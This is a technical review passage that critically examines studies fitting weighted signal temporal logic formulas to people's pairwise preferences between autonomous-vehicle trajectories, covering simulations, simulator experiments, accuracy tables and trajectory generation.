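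In the first test, the passenger's valuation was in the sample and all answers were free of errors. There was no limit on the number of questions. Over 100 runs, the results were:

| | Pedestrian, information gain | Pedestrian, random pairs | Overtaking, information gain | Overtaking, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median questions | 10 | 25.5 | 10 | 24 |
| Mean questions | 18.1 | 37.0 | 10.4 | 26.1 |
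| Standard deviation | 29.8 | 33.6 | 0.7 | 12.7 |
| Correct valuation found | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing questions by information gain more than halved the median number of questions, to 10, but did not change how often the program found the right valuation. If the sample contained 1,000 valuations, as in the earlier driving study, hardly any method could do better than this median, because ten answers with two options each can form only 1,024 different sequences. The large standard deviation in the pedestrian scenario comes from a few very long runs, which might be explained by valuations with nearly identical rankings.

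The second test varied u, with a limit of 20 questions. Agreement on the questions asked was almost always 100%, but with a small u the fitted valuation did poorly on the full set of pairs. Karagulle and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because many valuations match all 20 answers and nothing in the program favors the right one. With a larger u, agreement on all pairs reached 100%, and with u between 0.32 and 0.46 the program needed fewer than 12 questions. They therefore chose u from this range, although the guaranteed agreement there is only 21 to 66%.

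The overfitting is surprising because a small u makes answers nearly error-free, and greedy questioning should work best when answers are reliable. As long as two remaining valuations disagree about a pair, asking about that pair has a positive expected gain, so the program should keep separating them. One possible cause is numerical overflow. A smaller u requires larger scores, and exp(r) exceeds the range of double-precision numbers once r passes about 709.

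In the third test, the simulated passengers made mistakes. Whenever the model's probability for the preferred answer fell below a random number between 0.6 and 1, the passenger answered at random. This makes errors 25% more frequent than in the Bradley–Terry model, but they still occur mainly on close pairs. With u = 0.4 and at most 12 questions, the program found the correct valuation in 96% of pedestrian runs and 97% of overtaking runs. In the other runs, its choice agreed with the correct valuation on at least 89% of all pedestrian pairs and 79% of all overtaking pairs. These passengers resemble the program's own model of people, so the test is weak evidence of how the program would handle someone who misreads a video or changes their mind halfway through.

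The fourth test is the most realistic, because the true valuation was not in the sample. With u = 0.4 and a limit of 20 questions, the averages over 100 runs were:

| Scenario | Questions | Agreement on questions asked | Agreement on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 13.4 | 95.3% | 88.2% |
| Overtaking | 10.9 | 97.6% | 82.9% |

The averages are well below 20, so most runs probably ended because a valuation had reached 99% confidence. That valuation was certain to be wrong, and on average it misordered 12 to 17% of the pairs. A valuation reaches 99% when it explains the answers much better than the others in the sample, so a poor fit can reach it if none of them is good. Refitting the answers with Karagulle and colleagues' later integer program could find weights outside the sample, but that program doesn't produce the probabilities needed to choose questions.

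### The simulator study

Karagulle and colleagues then tested the method on 11 people in a driving simulator with a 250-degree screen. Professional racing drivers had recorded the trajectories in the same simulator, following simple prompts such as "aggressive" or "cautious". Participants sat in the driver's seat and watched two drives one after the other, which they could replay as often as they wanted. The researchers switched off the simulator's cabin motion, so participants had to judge acceleration and jerk by eye.

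Each participant answered at most 12 questions per scenario, with u = 0.36 and a confidence threshold of 99%. One scenario took less than 20 minutes. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

On average, the fitted valuations agreed with 94% of the answers used to fit them. The researchers tested them on three new questions per case, each comparing the trajectory with the highest fitted score against the lowest-ranked, the median or a randomly chosen one. The valuations agreed with 50 of the 63 new answers (79%). In the 17 cases where confidence reached 99%, they agreed with 44 of 51 (86%).

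Low confidence was a useful warning of poor validation results. In three of the four cases that didn't reach 99% confidence, the fit correctly predicted at most one of the three validation answers. Only one case that reached 99% did that badly. Perfect agreement on the training questions was a weaker indicator, since 73% of the cases with it also had perfect validation agreement, compared with 57% of all cases.

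The validation questions were easier than average, because every one involved the predicted favourite, and one set it against the predicted worst. A valuation could predict all three answers correctly and still rank the other 16 trajectories in the wrong order. That may be enough for a car that only needs to find the drive its passenger likes best. But the 79% is not comparable with the 83 to 88% in the fourth simulated test, which counted all pairs. With 63 answers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, even before accounting for the fact that they came from only 11 people.

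The study had no group that answered random questions, and its results don't show how well ordinary robustness would have predicted the same answers. It therefore supports the claim that twelve questions can be enough for a useful fit, but only the simulations provide evidence that choosing questions by information gain reduces the number needed.

Karagulle and colleagues also examined the question logs of six participants in the pedestrian scenario. The program showed three of them trajectories 2 and 10 as a pair, always in the first half of the session, but never paired 0 and 2, which look much more alike. This fits the idea that choosing questions by information gain tends to select pairs people can tell apart. The researchers had expected participants who replayed drives often to be hesitant and less consistent, but found no clear pattern. One participant requested five replays and another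 requested none, and the fits for both matched all their answers.

The fitted rankings sometimes put the two similar trajectories, 0 and 2, far apart. For one participant, trajectory 0 came second and trajectory 2 came eleventh, while for another, trajectory 2 came fifth and trajectory 0 thirteenth. Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that temporal logic can capture characteristics that a simple measure of distance between trajectories misses. It could also be an error in the fits. Neither participant compared these two trajectories directly, and the validation questions didn't compare them either, because neither trajectory was the predicted favourite of either participant.

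Adding a little random noise to a trajectory that one participant's fit ranked fourth made it violate the formula and fall to last place. Karagulle and colleagues present this as a benefit because the ranking responds to safety violations. However, the pedestrian formula requires the car's speed to be exactly zero for a short time, and almost any noise in the speed signal breaks that requirement. A car with an imperfect speed sensor could therefore reject a safe stop, regardless of the weights learned from the passenger's answers.

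## Testing a fitted formula on people's choices, unsafe trajectories and generated behaviour

A fitted formula should meet three goals, each of which needs its own test. It should predict the person's choices, which engineers can measure on answers held back from the fit. It should rank rule-breaking trajectories below lawful ones, which they can check on pairs of safe and unsafe trajectories. And when a planner searches for the trajectory with the highest score, the person should like the result, which only that person can judge.

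Karagulle and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on expressive power that earlier work only assumed that weighted STL can capture diverse preferences, and supported this assumption with experiments. The most detailed of the experiments with fixed questions is their driving study, published in May 2024.

### Held-out choices

The study had two scenarios. In one, a car approaches a stop sign. In the other, it approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the road, and can either stop or slow down enough to let her pass. For each scenario, Karagulle and colleagues simulated a hundred lawful drives, arranged them in fifty pairs and asked eight people which drive in each pair they preferred. The two drives in a pair had to differ by more than a minimum amount, which the researchers set by eye at the point where differences became hard to see. The test therefore excludes pairs of very similar drives,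 so accuracy on arbitrary pairs would probably be lower.

For each person, they split the fifty pairs at random into 35 for fitting and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times. They compared random sampling and gradient descent with two standard methods that use no formula. Both describe each drive with six numbers. Five come from its Fourier transform, which shows how much of the signal varies slowly or quickly, and the sixth is its ordinary robustness. The Bradley–Terry baseline scores each drive by a weighted sum of these numbers and fits the weights to the answers. The support vector machine takes the difference between the two drives' numbers and learns a curved boundary between "first drive preferred" and "second drive preferred".

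The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Weighted STL, gradient descent | 80.2 | 72.4 | not run | not run |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

At the stop sign, sampling and the two baselines perform almost equally well. Eight people with ten splits of 15 test pairs give 1,200 predictions, so sampling's lead of 0.3 points over the support vector machine amounts to about four predictions. At the crossing, its lead is 2.7 points, or about 32 predictions. But the splits reuse the same 400 answers, so the 2.7-point lead corresponds to about 11 answers.

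Gradient descent did worst, even though the researchers reported the best of its eleven runs. If they considered test accuracy when choosing that run, 72.4% is an overestimate.

Two other comparisons would help in interpreting these numbers. One is with ordinary robustness, which has no fitted weights. Karagulle and colleagues found that sampling improved on it, but their table of averages omits it, so the averages don't show how much the fitting contributed. The other, which they do not report, would use one participant's weights to predict another's answers. If most people liked the same drives at the crossing, a single set of weights might reach 91% for everyone, and the result would be little evidence of personalization.

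### Consistency as a ceiling

No method can reliably predict answers that a person gives more or less at random. Karagulle and colleagues asked the stop-sign questions twice to measure how consistently people answered. The share of answers that stay the same is related to the highest accuracy any model could reach, but does not equal it.

If someone repeats 82% of their answers when asked the same questions again, even a perfect model of their taste can match only between 82% and 90% of their answers, depending on why they are inconsistent. Someone who picks the drive they really prefer 90% of the time, independently on each question, gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a perfect model matches 90% of their answers. Someone who is certain about 64% of the pairs and guesses on the other 36% also repeats 82% of their answers, since half of their guesses coincide,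 but a perfect model matches only 82%. A test accuracy of 77% would be fairly close to the limit for either person, but for someone who never changes an answer, it would mean that errors on almost a quarter of their choices were due to the formula or the search.

The researchers report consistency for four of the eight participants, and every method predicted the choices of less consistent participants less accurately. This suggests that noise in the answers explains part of the gap between 77% and 100%, because a weakness specific to weighted STL would not affect the baselines. Participants who remembered their first answers would look more consistent than they are, which would make the estimated accuracy ceiling too high. The crossing has no such estimate because the researchers asked those questions only once.

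### How little eight people can establish

If two methods are equally good, so that each has an even chance of doing better for any given participant, one of them will still do better for at least seven of eight participants about 7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a simple count of wins could therefore establish a difference only if one method did better for all eight. The published averages don't show how many participants each method did better for.

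The results are also hard to generalize to other people. Even if a method worked well for all eight participants, it could still fail for up to 31% of the population, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes a random sample, but these participants were all between 25 and 35, and three quarters were men. Karagulle and colleagues call the study a pilot.

An earlier version shows how much such averages can move. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, in *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, report the same experiment with four participants. The test accuracies in the two versions, in per cent, are:

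| Method | Stop sign, four people | Stop sign, eight people | Pedestrian, four people | Pedestrian, eight people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 71 | 77.0 | 81 | 91.4 |
| Gradient descent | 67 | 72.4 | not run | not run |
| Bradley–Terry | 58 | 75.7 | 78 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 66 | 76.7 | 80 | 88.7 |

At the stop sign, sampling's lead over Bradley–Terry shrank from 13 points to 1.3. The baselines probably improved partly because their inputs were better. In the earlier version, they used only the Fourier transform, without the robustness score.

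Sampling's own accuracy at the crossing rose by ten points between the earlier version and the published one. Adding four people cannot fully explain the rise, because if the original four had kept their average of 81%, the new four would have needed an average above 100%. The formula also changed. As printed in the earlier version, the speed limit applies only when a pedestrian is present and the car is already past the crossing line. In the published version, it applies while the car is still approaching, which is when a passenger would notice the speed. The wording of the rule may therefore have affected accuracy more than the choice of fitting method did.

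### Safe against unsafe pairs

For the safety test, Karagulle and colleagues simulated a hundred drives that broke the stop-sign rule and paired each with a lawful one. They used the answers of one participant. First they trained each method only on that person's fifty choices between lawful drives, and tested it on all hundred mixed pairs. Then they added fifty of the mixed pairs to the training set, with the lawful drive marked as preferred, and tested on the other fifty. The methods chose the lawful drive in this share of test pairs:

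| Training pairs | Weighted STL, sampling | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful drives only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| With fifty mixed pairs added | 100% | 87% | 100% |

Weighted STL always orders mixed pairs correctly, because its soundness fixes their order before the fitting begins. In training, the fitted formula got 46 of the 50 lawful pairs right (92%), and its accuracy rose to 96% after the researchers added 50 mixed pairs. It would have reached 96 of 100 even if the weights had stayed the same.

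With lawful training pairs only, both baselines did worse than chance. They had to extrapolate from preferences between lawful drives. If this participant liked gentle braking, for example, a model that had learned only that preference would rank a rolling stop above any full stop, because its braking is gentler. One of the six inputs was the robustness score, whose sign alone separates safe from unsafe drives, but the training pairs contained no negative scores from which to learn this. In the earlier version, which lacked this input, Karagulle and colleagues report only 17% for Bradley–Terry and 15% for the support vector machine.

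The support vector machine's 100% after extra training (98% in the earlier version) differs in kind from the formula's 100%. A method that makes no mistakes on fifty test pairs could still have an error rate of up to about 6% on similar pairs, and a higher one on violations unlike those in the training set. Training a model this way also requires examples of violations, which must come from a simulator and may not be realistic.

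The study doesn't test the simpler remedy of checking the legal rules separately, as with fitted thresholds, and using the support vector machine to rank only the lawful drives. This combination would also choose the lawful drive every time, and would keep the support vector machine's accuracy on choices between lawful drives. The safety test is therefore good evidence for checking the rules explicitly, but it doesn't show that the weighted score is the best way to rank the lawful drives. Another advantage of the weighted score is that a planner can maximize it directly.

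The test is also circular, because the same formula scores the drives and determines which ones count as unsafe. It would give 100% even if the formula omitted an important rule, such as one about cyclists. The test also misses measurement errors. If a sensor reports 2.3 m when the true distance to a pedestrian is 1.8 m, a drive that breaks a two-metre rule gets a positive score under any weights. Detecting either kind of error requires judgements of safety that don't come from the formula.

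### The Reasonable Crowd comparisons

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) published a much larger set of human judgements about driving. They showed 65 people pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic situation and asked which was more reasonable. They collected 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Mehdipour and Belta, both co-authors, had helped introduce weighted STL a year earlier, but no published work appears to have fitted a weighted STL formula to these comparisons.

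Helou and colleagues instead tested a rulebook, in which experts rank 14 rules by priority. The better drive is the one whose most important broken rule has lower priority or, if that rule is the same for both drives, the one that violates it less. They compared the rulebook with models that learn from the size of each rule's violation, which they tested on traffic situations absent from the training data. The rulebook alone agreed with the majority-based labels on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted violations, reached 79.1%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3%. The random forest came close to the median participant, who agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time.

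These data would test weighted STL very differently from the stop-sign study. Only about 4% of the drives broke no rules, and the average drive broke four. Helou and colleagues report that the rulebook couldn't compare 118 pairs, mostly because keeping clear of vehicles on the left conflicted with keeping clear of vehicles on the right. The rulebook also can't rank two drives that break no rules, so fewer than 59 of the 1,682 pairs can consist of two lawful drives. If an engineer joined the 14 rules with "and", almost every comparison would be between two drives that broke rules, and the fitted weights would mainly reflect which violations people find worse.

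Soundness doesn't help with such pairs. In one pair, one drive hits a pedestrian and the other hits a vehicle. Of 34 participants, 29 preferred the drive that hit the vehicle, and the rulebook gives the same order because it ranks collisions with pedestrians as worse. Logistic regression and the random forest both got this pair wrong. A fitted weighted formula could make the same mistake because its weights determine the order of two violations, whereas a strict ranking of the rules prevents it.

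The weighted score might do better than the rulebook on another pair. One drive came much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred the second, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because staying on the correct side has higher priority. Suppose the clearance violation is 1 with a weight of 1, and the wrong-side violation is 0.1 with a weight of 5. The drives then score −1 and −0.5, which matches the participants' preference, even though a wrong-side violation still counts five times as much as a clearance violation of the same size.

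An engineer could test this idea without writing a full formula. If v₁ to v₁₄ are a drive's violation sizes, the weighted score of an "and" over the violated rules is

−max(w₁·v₁, …, w₁₄·v₁₄).

Logistic regression uses the sum of the weighted violations, while this score uses only the largest. Fitting both to the same pairs would show whether people judge a drive by its worst fault, which is one of the main assumptions behind weighted STL, or by all its faults together. Ranking drives that break no rules would still require recomputing the margins from the trajectories, because the published violation sizes are zero whenever a drive obeys a rule.

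How one measures each violation matters too. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same comparisons to validate 19 driving rules and a more flexible kind of rulebook, and report that both align well with human judgement. By default, they measure a clearance violation by its worst moment, as robustness does, but also offer a version that adds up the violations over time. They note that a drive with many small violations can rank above one with a single brief but larger violation under the default measure, and below it under the other.

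The dataset is also a limited test of personalization, because its labels combine everyone's answers and participants were asked which drive was more reasonable, not which one they would rather ride in. But participants gave an average of 624 answers each, so the dataset could support individual fits if each answer can be traced to the person who gave it.

### Generating a drive from the fitted score

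To generate a trajectory, a planner reverses the roles in the fitting problem. The weights are now fixed numbers, and the planner looks for the control inputs, such as acceleration and steering, that lead to the highest weighted robustness:

maximize over the inputs: r(s), where s is the trajectory that the inputs produce.

If the machine's equations of motion are linear, a MILP solver can handle this, because the weights are now constants. Karagulle and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Cardona, Kamale and Vasile for this encoding. The method concentrates on the "or" choices in a formula, which are the difficult part because the planner has to decide, for example, which of two regions to visit.

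The safety guarantee still holds for the generated trajectory. If the machine can produce at least one trajectory with a positive score, the highest score is also positive, and by soundness the trajectory with that score satisfies the formula. If a time limit stops the solver early, the program should check that the score is positive before using the result. The guarantee also assumes that the real machine follows the planned trajectory.

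The running example shows what the weights do in this step. Suppose the car has to arrive on time, so a wider path around the pedestrian requires a higher speed. A minimum distance of p metres then means a top speed of 3p − 3 metres per second. Drives A (4 m and 9 m/s) and B (3 m and 6 m/s) both fit this relation. With the time weights at 1, the score is

min(w₁·(p − 2), w₂·(13 − 3p)).

The first term rises with distance and the second falls, so the best drive is the one at which they are equal:

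| w₂/w₁ | Minimum distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 m | 6 m/s (drive B) |
| 0.5 | 3.4 m | 7.2 m/s |
| 1 | 3.75 m | 8.25 m/s |
| 2 | 4 m | 9 m/s (drive A) |

The planner usually finds a drive that the passenger has never seen. With a ratio of 0.5, for instance, B ranks above A, but neither is the best drive.

The table also shows why good predictions don't guarantee good driving. Correctly predicting the answer "A is better than B" requires only a ratio above 1, but such ratios generate drives with distances from 3.75 m to almost 4.33 m, where the car reaches the speed limit. With a ratio of 100, the planner would choose a speed only 0.02 m/s below the limit. The second answer in the running example, that E is better than F, keeps the ratio below 1.5 and narrows the range to between 3.75 m and 3.91 m. Without it, the generated drive depends on which of many equally accurate valuations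 the fitting program returns.

In the later simulator study, Karagulle and colleagues came closer to testing what a planner needs, because every validation question included the drive with the highest fitted score. But those drives were recordings, so the study didn't test whether the formula can be used to find good drives outside the recorded set.

### The robot navigation test

In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues ran the whole process, from comparisons to new trajectories, on the simulated robot that must visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an obstacle. The planner chooses the robot's acceleration at each step.

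Karagulle and colleagues drew ten random weight valuations, generated the best trajectory for each and grouped the trajectories into five pairs. They then made three sets of preferences over these pairs: an original set, a copy with one answer flipped and a copy with all five flipped. They fitted the weights to each set with their integer program and generated a new trajectory from each fit. They conclude from the differences among the three new trajectories that the method responds to even small changes in preferences and captures the diversity of preferences.

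The test shows that the steps work together and that changing an answer can change the path. It is less clear whether the new path matches the changed answer. Many valuations fit the five answers equally well, just as one answer in the car example allows distances from 3.75 m to 4.33 m, and a solver may return a different valuation after any change to the problem. The paper doesn't report refitting the original five answers several times from different solver starting points. If those paths differed as much as they did after the changed answer, the solver could account for the new path. The paper also describes no human participants, so nobody judged whether a generated path suited the preferences behind it.

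Sensitivity to a single answer can also be a drawback. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake, a set of five contains at least one mistake 41% of the time, so a robot that changes its route after one flipped answer will often do so because of a mistake. More comparisons would help. It would also help to choose, from the valuations that fit equally well, one whose path changes little when any single answer is removed.

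### People's judgements of generated drives

In a 2024 pilot by the Michigan group, four people judged drives generated from their own fitted weights. Each participant first drove towards a pedestrian crossing several times in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, discarded any drives they disliked, and then answered up to twenty comparison questions. The program used the fitted formula to pick the best of the participant's own drives. It then generated a new drive, balancing closeness to that recording against a high score and requiring the score to be positive.

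The researchers used the recording to keep the driving natural, because a formula about distance, acceleration and jerk doesn't cover where in its lane a car should be. When they left the recording out in simulations, the cars got higher scores by crawling or by steering to the edge of the lane, away from the pedestrian. Also in simulation, the positive-score constraint made the generated drive keep the required distance when the recorded one came too close to the pedestrian.

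The participants compared the generated drive with their own recording without knowing which was which, and three of the four preferred the recording because it seemed smoother. Three of the four also preferred the generated drive to a second generated version, which they found unnatural. If four people chose at random, three or more would pick a given option 31% of the time, so both results are weak evidence. The researchers suggest that the generated drive was less smooth because the planner used a simplified linear model of the car, and the simulated car could not follow the planned path exactly.

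Neither comparison isolates the effect of the fitted weights, because the program had also used them to choose the starting recording. A direct test would generate two drives with the same planner and starting recording, one using the passenger's own weights and the other using another passenger's weights or equal weights. The passenger would then choose between the drives without knowing which was which.
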